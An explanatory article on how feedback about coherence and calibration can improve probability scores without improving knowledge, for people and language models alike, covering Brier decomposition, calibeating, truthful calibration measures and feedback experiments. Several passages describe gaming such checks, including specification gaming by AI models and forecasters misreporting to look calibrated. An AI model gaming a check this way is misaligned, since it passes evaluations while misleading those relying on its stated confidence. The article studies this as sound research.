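# When coherence and calibration feedback teaches experts and AI models to pass checks without knowing more

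## What are coherence, calibration and knowledge, and why give feedback on the first two?

An assessor is a person or computer model that gives answers with a probability or level of confidence attached. Examples include a meteorologist who announces a 70% chance of rain, a physician who puts the chance of pneumonia at one in five, and a language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) that names a river with 90% confidence. Psychologists have given people feedback on such probabilities since at least the late 1950s, and AI developers now use similar feedback to train models.

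The feedback usually concerns either coherence or calibration. Probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability, so the chance of rain and the chance of no rain should sum to 1. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Knowledge is a grasp of the subject that lets the assessor tell wet days from dry ones in advance. An assessor can improve on coherence and calibration without learning anything about the subject.

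### Why not simply check the answers?

Often nobody can check an answer against the truth when it is given. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, years after the models have answered. For some judgements, the truth never becomes known. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, give an instructor's grade and a judge's sentence as examples. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) adds the example of a chess program that plays better than any human. A correct evaluation of the position exists, but no person can supply it.

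Even when experts learn the outcomes of their judgements, those outcomes can mislead them. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, retell the case of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. When they tip badly, his guess looks sound, though the poor service may have caused the bad tips. People can also fail to learn from the outcomes they see. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet one study found them no better calibrated than lay people on how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention.

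Coherence avoids these problems because checking it requires no outcomes. Anyone can add up two probabilities as soon as the assessor gives them. Calibration requires outcomes, but only past ones, so a forecaster's record can help us judge a forecast for next year. Wright and colleagues conclude that when events lie in the far future and no external standard exists, all we can do is make sure the judgements are coherent.

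There is some evidence that coherence can stand in for accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, with a correlation above 0.9 for some of the rules they checked. But when they adjusted a forecaster to make it more consistent, its accuracy did not improve. The link is weaker in people, where most of the studies that Mellers and colleagues review found only a weak connection between coherence and accuracy.

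### Coherence and consistency

The rules of probability limit which answers can be true together. If one event implies another, it cannot be the likelier of the two. The chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Paleka and colleagues use ten such rules. In one of their examples, a forecaster breaks the simplest rule by giving 60% to a Democratic win in a presidential election and 60% to a Republican one, which adds up to more than 100%. If the forecaster is willing to bet at those odds, an opponent can sell them a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying one dollar if that party wins. The opponent collects $1.20, pays out at most a dollar, and keeps at least twenty cents whoever wins.

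Real assessors are never perfectly coherent, since the same election model may return 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure how large a profit an opponent could guarantee, and count a failure only when that profit is at least about as large as it would be if the two parties' probabilities added up to 110%.

Consistency is the broader property of giving answers that agree across repetitions, wordings or related questions. In one study that Mellers and colleagues describe, 27 general practitioners read 45 written cases and estimated the probability of heart failure in each. Five cases appeared twice. The two estimates differed by more than ten percentage points in 38% of these repeats, and by more than twenty in 13%. The researchers could measure this inconsistency without knowing which patients had heart failure.

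They could not say which doctors were right. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, observed that a set of forecasts may satisfy every axiom and still be worthless for predicting what happens. Wright and colleagues compare coherence to the reliability of a measuring stick. A metre rule that is really 99 cm long gives the same wrong reading every time.

### Calibration without discrimination

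Calibration compares a stated probability with how often events given that probability happen over many cases. It doesn't show whether the assessor can tell one case from another. That ability, called discrimination or resolution, means giving different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, distinguish calibration from discrimination with a hypothetical case from the psychologists Liberman and Tversky. A doctor gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. About half the children are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but has no discrimination because every child got the same number. Stone and Opel compare this doctor with a second one, who makes extreme predictions and is often wrong. The second doctor is less well calibrated but knows more, because the cases predicted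 to be boys do contain more boys than the cases predicted to be girls.

Even the first doctor knows that boys make up half of births. Yates points out that a good constant forecast takes some background knowledge, such as the usual default rate on personal loans, which a banker could name but most lay people could not. But a forecaster needs to know only the overall rate for the class to be perfectly calibrated.

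### The Brier score and its parts

The most common overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome d, where d is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − dᵢ)²

Lower is better. A 70% forecast costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an assessor gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Suppose the assessor believes the chance is p and reports q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so shading the report in either direction worsens the expected score. Some plausible scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an assessor who believed 60% would do best to report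 100%. A proper score rewards the assessor for reporting its belief honestly, even if that belief is poorly informed.

To see what lies behind a score, group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts at level fₖ, let rₖ be the share of those events that happened, and let r be the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = r(1 − r) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − rₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(rₖ − r)²

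or, in words,

**Brier score = variability of the outcomes + calibration error − discrimination.**

The variability term depends only on the events, so the assessor can't change it. Yates shows why it has to be subtracted before assessors are compared. One diagnostician scores 0.13 and another 0.23, so the first looks better. But only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second one's. Subtracting the variability (0.09 for the first and about 0.25 for the second) reverses the order. The first diagnostician did worse than someone who predicted the base rate for every patient.

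The same formula applies to both doctors. In the table, half of all children are boys, and the second doctor is assumed to guess right 80% of the time for either sex. The second-to-last row changes that doctor's numbers, and the last row changes the doctor's knowledge.

| What the doctor does | Variability | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% for every child | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
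| Says 100% or 0%, right 80% of the time | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Makes the same guesses, says 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Learns a better sign, right 90% of the time, says 90% or 10% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Three of the four rows show perfect calibration, and they run from no knowledge of the individual child to a good deal.

Real forecasts show the same spread. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, scored a statistical model on 384 Champions League matches. Its home-win and draw forecasts had identical Brier scores of 0.1849. When the forecasts were grouped into fixed intervals, both had tiny calibration errors, 0.0035 for home wins and 0.0010 for draws. Discrimination was 0.0644 for home wins but only 0.0036 for draws, so the forecasts distinguished likely home wins from other matches but barely did so for draws.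 The draw forecasts scored as well only because draws are rarer and so less variable. Grouping the forecasts differently changes these figures somewhat, but the gap in discrimination stays wide.

A developer who looks only at calibration can make a model's predictions much worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for adjusting the probabilities given by image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. Averaged over seven classifiers and a set of 100 categories, the method cut calibration error, measured category by category, to less than a tenth of its former size, the lowest of all the methods compared. But accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled, making it the worst of all the methods. The adjusted probabilities could also be incoherent, because those for a given picture need not sum to 1.

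### What the feedback contains

Outcome feedback is information about whether a particular judgement was right, such as confirmation that the patient did have pneumonia. Performance feedback describes the assessor's overall record. It may be a single score or, more usefully, a calibration graph, which plots the stated probabilities against the share of judgements at each probability that proved correct. Environmental feedback is information about the subject matter. Stone and Opel give the example of telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia.

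These types of feedback carry different information. A calibration graph might show a physician that of the patients given a 90% chance of pneumonia, 70% had it. The physician can then say 70% when 90% first comes to mind, but the graph doesn't help identify which patients are in the 70%. Information about fever does help with that, but it doesn't show that the physician's estimates are too high. When Stone and Opel gave the two types of feedback to separate groups, only performance feedback reduced overconfidence, and only environmental feedback improved discrimination. A single outcome provides a little of both kinds of information, but it also depends heavily on chance.

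Feedback on coherence is a kind of performance feedback, because it describes the assessor's answers rather than the subject they are about. An assessor who is told that two probabilities sum to 1.2 when they should sum to 1 learns that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one or by how much.

### The same signals in the training of a model

Training feedback changes a language model directly, without the model reading a calibration graph and thinking it over. For any prompt, the model assigns probabilities to possible outputs. In reinforcement learning, developers sample some of these outputs, a formula gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing the expected reward over a set of prompts. Any behavior that raises the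 reward therefore tends to become more common. Other training methods also act on the model directly, but they minimize a number called the loss.

The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs nothing, and according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) such training often makes calibration worse. The remedy in that paper is to have the model state a confidence q along with its answer and to subtract a Brier score from the reward:

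reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence now earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

Models can also be rewarded for consistency. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question many times. Every answer that matches the most common one earns 1, and the rest earn 0. This majority-vote reward uses only the model's own answers, unlike the correctness-and-Brier reward, which requires a known right answer for every question.

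### More knowledge, relabelling or gaming

If feedback raises an assessor's coherence or calibration score, the assessor may have gained knowledge, like the doctor who learned a better sign and went from being right 80% of the time to 90%.

The assessor may instead have relabelled the same judgements with different confidence. The doctor who says 80% instead of 100% sorts the children exactly as before. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, saw something similar when they gave people performance feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts. Their subjects began to manage the probability scale and switched from two-digit probabilities to one-digit ones. Calibration improved for those who received calibration feedback, in a single step between the second and third sessions.

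Relabelling can be valuable. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in an early review of research on calibration, called good calibration critical for optimal decision-making. A patient who would accept a risky treatment only if the diagnosis were at least 90% certain will wrongly accept it if the physician says 100% when the correct figure is 80%. Correcting the stated probability prevents this mistake, even though the physician knows no more medicine than before.

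Gaming a check means meeting it in a way that defeats its purpose. If the second doctor stops guessing and says 50% for every child, calibration error drops from 0.04 to zero, but the parents lose the only information the doctor had. The Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.25, which shows the loss that a calibration check alone would miss.

None of this requires a wish to cheat. Yates found that people tended to forecast 50% when they felt they knew little about an event, and that this feeling had very little to do with how good their forecasts were. A doctor could fall back on 50% out of modesty. The AI literature defines the equivalent in models without reference to motive. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) cites a standard definition of specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. *AI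 Finds A Way* (2026) notes that a system found doing this is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers wrote it.

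## Can an assessor be coherent and calibrated and still know nothing?

Yes, an assessor can easily be coherent and calibrated and still know nothing. The doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy comes close, knowing only how common boys are. A forecaster who doesn't know even that can use a simple randomized procedure to stay calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events. Making answers coherent guarantees a better score, but this also requires no knowledge of the events.

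### What a coherent repair guarantees

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave two arguments for coherence. One was a betting argument like the election example. The other was that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that both arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) proved the result about scores for every continuous proper scoring rule. They also proved that any alternative to a coherent set does worse than it in at least one possible outcome.

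Suppose an assessor gives event A a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.4. We can plot this pair as the point (0.8, 0.4). The perfect answer is (1, 0) if A happens and (0, 1) if it does not. The coherent answers lie on the straight line between those two corners, and the summed squared error is the squared distance from the assessor's point to the corner that matches the outcome. Moving the point to the nearest place on the line, (0.7, 0.3), brings it closer to both corners. This is called coherent projection, and researchers have also applied it to the judgements of real analysts.

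| Probabilities for A and not-A | Squared error if A happens | Squared error if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 (incoherent) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The projection improves the score by 0.02 whether or not A happens. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) restates the theorem and gives the size of the guaranteed gain. For an event and its opposite under squared error, the gain is half the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, here 0.2² / 2. Someone who had never heard of A could make the same correction and gain the same 0.02, so the gain carries no information about A.

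The last two rows of the table are as coherent as the second, so a coherence check would pass all three. If A happens, an assessor who keeps the 0.4 and lowers the 0.8 to 0.6 does worse than with the original answer, and one who replaces both numbers with an invented 0.2 and 0.8 does much worse. Both do better than the original if A does not happen. Choosing well among the three coherent pairs takes some knowledge of A. Only pairs that put the probability of A between about 0.684 and 0.707 beat the original answer in both cases.

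Even the nearest coherent pair depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the pair is about 0.71 and 0.29, although nothing about A has changed.

When events are related in other ways, the gain can vary with the outcome. In an example from Predd and colleagues, event E cannot happen unless F does, but a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F only 0.55. The nearest coherent answer is 0.75 for both. This change reduces the squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if F happens without E, so the forecaster can count on a reduction of only 0.08. The repair uses the logical fact that E requires F, but that fact doesn't show which events will happen.

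### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Calibration compares the answers with what happened, so it seems like a better test. But Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster must be certain in advance of passing it.

Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, learns whether it rained, and then forecasts again. We can select days by any rule that uses only what he knew the day before, such as choosing every day with a forecast near 30%. If he is coherent, he must believe with probability 1 that, as the number of selected days grows, the share with rain will come to match his average forecast for them. Each forecast already takes account of everything he knows, including his past errors, so from his point of view any remaining errors are due to chance and will average out.

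Suppose the forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Years later, feedback shows that the maximum exceeded his figure on 80% of days. Anyone else would conclude that he guesses too low. But under his own probabilities each day is a fresh toss of a fair coin, so he has to attribute the record to bad luck. In Dawid's words, he "must completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated".

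He also cannot correct himself and stay coherent. If it has rained on only 20% of the days he gave a 30% chance, he might say 20% the next time 30% comes to mind. He would then be giving one event two probabilities on the same information, because he already knew his record when he thought of 30%. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, not a reason to ignore one's record, since no realistic forecaster is that sure of himself. Real assessors can use calibration feedback because they are not perfectly coherent.

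Seidenfeld concluded in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that long-run calibration gives no ground for preferring one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run. In the short run, a calibration score encourages forecasters to hedge. A surgeon with a frail patient could protect her record by quoting the survival rate for the whole hospital, which is easier to predict than whether this patient will survive.

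Being certain of calibration is different from being calibrated. Dawid shows that, under mild conditions, a forecaster will become calibrated if the possibilities he started with include the true process behind the weather. But he can also become calibrated with a false model. For example, he might assume that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the day before. After r rainy days out of n, his forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If rain actually comes in spells, so that a wet day tends to follow a wet day, his forecast still settles at the overall frequency of rain. He is then calibrated, though he has ignored his most useful clue, which is whether it rained the day before. His error shows up on days that follow a rainy day, because it rains on more of them than he forecast.

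### How to be calibrated on any sequence

The forecaster with the false model still needs the frequency of rain to stabilize. Foster and Vohra removed that condition in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). They treated forecasting as a game against an opponent, called Nature, who picks the weather to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster has to follow a fixed rule, Nature can keep him from being calibrated by making it rain exactly when his forecast is below 50%. But if he may choose his forecasts partly at random, some procedures keep him calibrated in the long run whatever Nature does.

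The original proof was long. Foster and Hart (2021) give a much simpler procedure in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. The forecaster may use only evenly spaced probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%.

1. For each of these probabilities, count the rainy days among the days when he used it, and subtract the number there should have been. If he has said 30% on 20 days, there should have been 6 rainy days. If there were 8, the gap at 30% is +2.
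2. If some probability has a gap of exactly zero, announce it. An unused probability counts as zero.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring probabilities where the lower one has a positive gap (too much rain) and the higher one a negative gap (too little). Such a pair always exists, because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive.
4. Pick one of the two at random, giving the one with the smaller gap the better chance, in inverse proportion to the gaps.

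Suppose the gap is +2 at 30% and −1 at 40%. The forecaster says 30% with probability one third and 40% with probability two thirds. If it rains, a forecast of 40% shrinks its gap from −1 to −0.4, while a forecast of 30% widens its gap from +2 to +2.7. If it stays dry, a forecast of 30% shrinks its gap and a forecast of 40% widens its gap. The chances in step 4 make the expected harm nearly cancel the expected help, whether or not it rains. The remainder is small because the two probabilities are close together, and it gets smaller on a finer scale.

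A variant of this procedure reduces the long-run calibration error to half the spacing between the permitted probabilities, or half a percentage point for a forecaster who uses whole percentages. The random element is slight. Foster (1999) observed in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* that the randomness in an earlier procedure of the same kind hides only the last digit of the forecast. Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster needs no randomness if the test treats nearby forecasts, such as 69.9% and 70%, as almost the same.

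The forecaster uses only his own past forecasts and their outcomes, so he could mix rainy days with football matches and elections without changing the procedure. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it repairs the past record and makes no prediction. They add that the good calibration of well-known election forecasters and of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, is unsurprising because calibration is so easy to achieve. They don't suggest that these forecasters consciously use such a procedure, and they point out that forecasters also face tests of accuracy such as the Brier score.

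A stricter test may not catch the ignorant forecaster, even though checking the days after rain catches the one with the false model. A forecaster who randomizes and knows which subsets of days the tester will check can stay calibrated on those as well. Mathematicians have extended this result from calibration to any statistical test that the tester fixes in advance. In practice, the guarantees hold only over long runs, and the forecaster has to learn the outcomes as he goes. Someone who must answer a thousand questions before hearing any results can't use the procedure, so he would have to know at least the base rate to be calibrated.

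### Calibration scores that reward misreporting

An ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test, and a knowledgeable one can sometimes get a better score by hiding what he knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that runs in three-day cycles. The chance of rain is 50% on the first day, the second day is always dry, and the third is always wet. A forecaster who knows this and reports it honestly says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 cycles, though, it might by chance rain on 55 of the first days, which would leave him with a small calibration error.

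A strategic forecaster can avoid even that. If it rains on the first day, he says 50% again on the second day, though he knows it will be dry. If the first day is dry, he says 50% on the third day, though he knows it will rain. Exactly half of his 50% days are then rainy, so his calibration error is zero. But he has replaced one sure forecast in every cycle with 50%, so his Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

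The example is artificial, but Haghtalab and colleagues found that nearly all the calibration measures they examined let a strategic forecaster score better than an honest one. For one common measure, they proved that the strategic forecaster can do much better on any series of independent events whose chances stay away from 0 and 1. They propose scoring a random selection of the days, so that the forecaster cannot tell which past errors will count and has little to gain from cancelling them. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found that forecasters can also gain by exaggerating their uncertainty when they are scored with a measure designed around the needs of decision-makers.

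When an assessor answers all the questions before learning any outcomes, the easiest way to look calibrated is to give everyone the average. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) imagine patients whose true risks are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If a doctor says 50% for everybody, her calibration error shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows. If she instead reports each patient's exact risk, she never uses the same number twice, so the usual measure compares each forecast with a single outcome, which is 0 or 1. Her measured error is then at least one third, however many patients she sees. Grouping similar forecasts together reduces this problem but doesn't remove the incentive to report the average. Hartline and colleagues proved that, for every calibration measure then known, replacing all the forecasts with their average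 never makes the measured error worse, whatever the outcomes.

They also found a measure that fixes this. It splits the forecasts into two groups at a random point between 0 and 1, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each group, and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of cases, and averages over all possible splits. The expected result has two parts. One is zero when the forecasts are the true probabilities, and the other is chance variation that the forecasts can't affect. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score.

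The informed doctor still gains only a tiny advantage over the one who says 50% to everybody. The advantage is the variance of the true risks divided by the number of patients, so it vanishes as the sample grows. A calibration measure should behave this way, since both doctors are calibrated, but it means that even a truthful calibration measure cannot replace a measure of discrimination. The fix also doesn't automatically carry over to questions with several possible answers. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a truthful two-outcome measure is no longer truthful when applied to the assessor's confidence in its chosen answer, and gives a corrected version.

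Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can both tell calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in the long run and make honesty the best policy in every situation. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance of rain for ten days, all ten happen to be dry, and he knows that the next ten will be wet. If he honestly switches to 100%, his record at 50% stays at zero rainy days out of ten, but if he keeps saying 50%, it becomes ten out of twenty, which looks perfectly calibrated. Ten dry days in a row have a chance of about one in a thousand at those odds, and longer runs are far rarer. Gokul and colleagues accordingly constructed measures under which the expected gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts, so a well-chosen measure can make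 this form of gaming practically useless over a long record.

### Calibeating

Another reply is to ask for both calibration and expertise. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days, and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. A third says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days. This forecaster is miscalibrated but separates the days perfectly, and would always be right if they changed 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score, and ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise.

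Calibration error is easy to remove with hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, every 70% can be changed to 40%. Correcting every forecast this way lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration error. Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can get the same improvement as he goes along, for any forecasts and any weather, by replacing each original forecast with the share of rainy days among the earlier days that had the same forecast. They call this "calibeating" because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the old ones' calibration error.

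The rule changes the forecasts of the forecaster who says 75% and 25% to 100% and 0% once each number has come up, which lowers the Brier score from 0.0625 to nearly zero. For the forecaster who always says 50%, the rule still produces something close to 50%, so the score stays near 0.25.

The corrections take time to learn. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that calibeating is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem, doing nearly as well over time as the best single fixed forecast. The learner solves this problem separately for each probability the original forecaster uses. For the Brier score, the total shortfall grows with the number of different probabilities but only with the logarithm of the number of days, and no method can improve on that rate. A forecaster who uses a hundred different probabilities therefore takes much longer to correct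 than one who uses ten.

Foster and Hart, who introduced calibeating, showed in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual measure is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, not just squared error. Calibeating, however, can depend on the rule. In one of their examples, one perfectly calibrated forecaster calibeats another under squared error but not under a different proper rule. Every decision problem generates a proper scoring rule based on the consequences of acting on a wrong forecast, so two users who face different consequences can disagree about which of two calibrated forecasters is more useful. The simple running-average correction still works for all proper rules in which a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the score. For the remaining bounded rules, Foster and Hart give a more elaborate procedure.

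Calibration is still useful. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were too low, so the buying team had learned to order more than they predicted. When a far more accurate and well-calibrated model replaced the old one, the company lost money until the buyers stopped adding to the forecasts. If both models had been calibrated, the buyers could have used either one's forecasts without adjusting them.

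### Why new numbers cannot separate old cases

Calibeating improves the score of the forecaster who says 75% and 25% because that forecaster had already separated the wet days from the dry ones. It doesn't help the one who says 50% every day, and no other relabelling could, because a rule that replaces 50% with another number gives wet and dry days the same new number.

The same reasoning applies to any set of forecasts. As Foster and Hart show, once the groups of cases with the same forecast are fixed, the lowest possible Brier score comes from labelling each group with its observed frequency. In the terms of the Brier formula,

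lowest Brier score from any relabelling = variability of the outcomes − discrimination.

Relabelling can remove only the calibration error. It leaves discrimination unchanged if it gives different groups different numbers, and lowers it if it merges groups with different frequencies. This is why the doctor kept the same discrimination when moving from 100% to 80%, but lost it by giving every child 50%. Foster and Hart extend the result to all proper scoring rules, and the same relabelling is best under each.

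The argument covers only changes that depend on the stated probability alone. A correction that also uses other information, such as the type of question or the assessor's other answers, may separate cases that the assessor gave the same probability. For example, suppose an assessor gives A a probability of 0.8 in two cases, but gives not-A 0.4 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Coherent projection lowers the first 0.8 to 0.7 and leaves the second unchanged. If A happens less often in cases like the first, this improves discrimination by using information that was already in the assessor's answers about not-A.

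## What do people learn from feedback on their calibration?

A person who sees their own calibration graph can make the same kind of correction as calibeating, by saying 70% where they used to say 90%. Most experiments suggest that people learn little more than to lower their confidence. This reduces their overconfidence, but they get no better at telling which answers are right. Some lower their confidence even where it was already too low, which makes their calibration worse.

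### One round of feedback

The most intensive experiment is the first of two in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). In each of 11 sessions, subjects answered 200 general knowledge questions, choosing between two possible answers and giving the probability that their choice was right. After every session, each subject received a calibration graph and several scores, and discussed them with the experimenters for 5 to 10 minutes.

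*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that training with feedback on calibration reduced the average overconfidence of 12 subjects from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0, and their calibration error from 0.015 to 0.005. Almost all of this improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and the later sessions, with about 2,000 more questions, added very little. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

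Koriat and colleagues took the sudden gain as a sign that the subjects had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. One graph is enough to show someone that the answers they are 90% sure of are right only 75% of the time. Progress over the 11 sessions would probably have been slower if the subjects had been learning to judge the evidence better. According to Stone and Opel, the subjects' discrimination did not improve.

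When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether the adjustment carried over to other tasks, they found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. If people had simply learned that they are right only 75% of the time when they feel nearly certain, they could have applied that lesson to any subject. Koriat and colleagues concluded that overconfidence must come partly from how people weigh the evidence before they choose a number, and not only from trouble turning feelings into numbers.

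They tested this without giving any feedback. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then another ten after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Overconfidence dropped from 9.1 points to 2.8, about as much as the 11 sessions had reduced it. The share of correct answers rose from 63% to 67%, and discrimination rose from 0.009 to 0.018, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

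In a second experiment with 200 volunteers, some had to write one reason supporting their answer, some one reason contradicting it, and some both. Calibration improved reliably only in the group that wrote just the contradicting reason, where the calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.009. The share of correct answers hardly changed in any group. It seems that people normally look for support for the answer they have chosen, so asking for more support changes nothing, while asking for an objection lowers their confidence. Writing an objection can therefore provide some of the benefit of a calibration graph, and a course that combines feedback with this kind of exercise may reduce confidence for more than one reason.

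About a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training. On those tasks, a general habit of lowering their probabilities could only have made their calibration worse.

### Feedback about discrimination

If people learn to adjust their numbers from a calibration graph, perhaps they could learn to separate cases better from a discrimination score. Benson and Önkal tested this idea with forecasts of football games. One group received feedback on calibration, another on discrimination, and a third on covariance, which measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together. A fourth group learned only the outcomes.

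Calibration feedback improved calibration, mostly by reducing overconfidence, but had no effect on discrimination. Discrimination feedback didn't improve either. People given covariance feedback did little better than people told only the outcomes, which had very little effect.

It makes sense that discrimination feedback failed, because a forecaster can do little with it. A low score means that the games given a 70% chance ended in wins about as often as the games given a 40% chance. The forecaster learns that some games are in the wrong group, but not which ones or what to look for in the next set. To sort the games correctly, they would need to learn something about football, such as which injuries matter.

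An earlier study by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found the opposite, that personal feedback improved discrimination but left calibration unchanged. Stone and Opel think this result may be an artefact of how the study measured discrimination. Subjects had to come up with their own answers to general knowledge questions instead of choosing between two. They left more than a third of the questions blank, and the researchers dropped these from the analysis, so each person supplied only a few judgements. Sharp and colleagues suggested that feedback may have made people anxious about being evaluated, which could have led them to use more of the probability scale.

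When there are few judgements, simply using more probabilities can raise a discrimination score. Suppose someone gets 10 of 20 questions right and states the same confidence for all of them. All the answers fall into one group, so discrimination is zero. If they instead spread the questions at random over ten levels of confidence, two to a level, some pairs will happen to be both right or both wrong. The expected score rises to about 0.12, although the confidence levels mean nothing. That is higher than the 0.09 scored by the doctor who guesses a baby's sex correctly 80% of the time.

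This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is correct. The same reasoning applies to Benson and Önkal's subjects, who responded to calibration and discrimination feedback by using fewer different probabilities. This would have lowered their discrimination scores and could have hidden a small real gain. A better experiment would have everyone choose from the same fixed set of probabilities and make the same number of judgements.

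### The art history experiment

Stone and Opel ran such an experiment with 84 psychology students who knew little about art. The students were shown slides, mostly of paintings and sculptures, each with two possible periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance. They gave the probability that the work came from the later period, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Everyone judged 100 slides, had a 45-minute break for training, and then judged 100 new ones.

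The scale used to record people's judgements can hide their ability to discriminate between cases. Most earlier studies asked people to choose an answer and say how likely it was to be right. Suppose a doctor correctly gives half the babies a 75% chance of being a boy and the other half a 25% chance. On that scale, the doctor would answer "boy" for the first half and "girl" for the second, with 75% confidence each time. Because the confidence is always the same, the doctor appears to have no discrimination. Asking for the probability of a fixed event, such as the baby being a boy, avoids this problem.

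During the break, 29 students received performance feedback. Each saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for a few minutes, especially the need to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. Another 30 students heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise the four periods in the study and got a handout to keep. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task.

The researchers also had to deal with the hard-easy effect, people's tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. It arises because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. On the first test, students in the group without training had an average confidence of about 77% on hard slides and 80% on easy ones, but they got 58% of the hard slides and 75% of the easy ones right.

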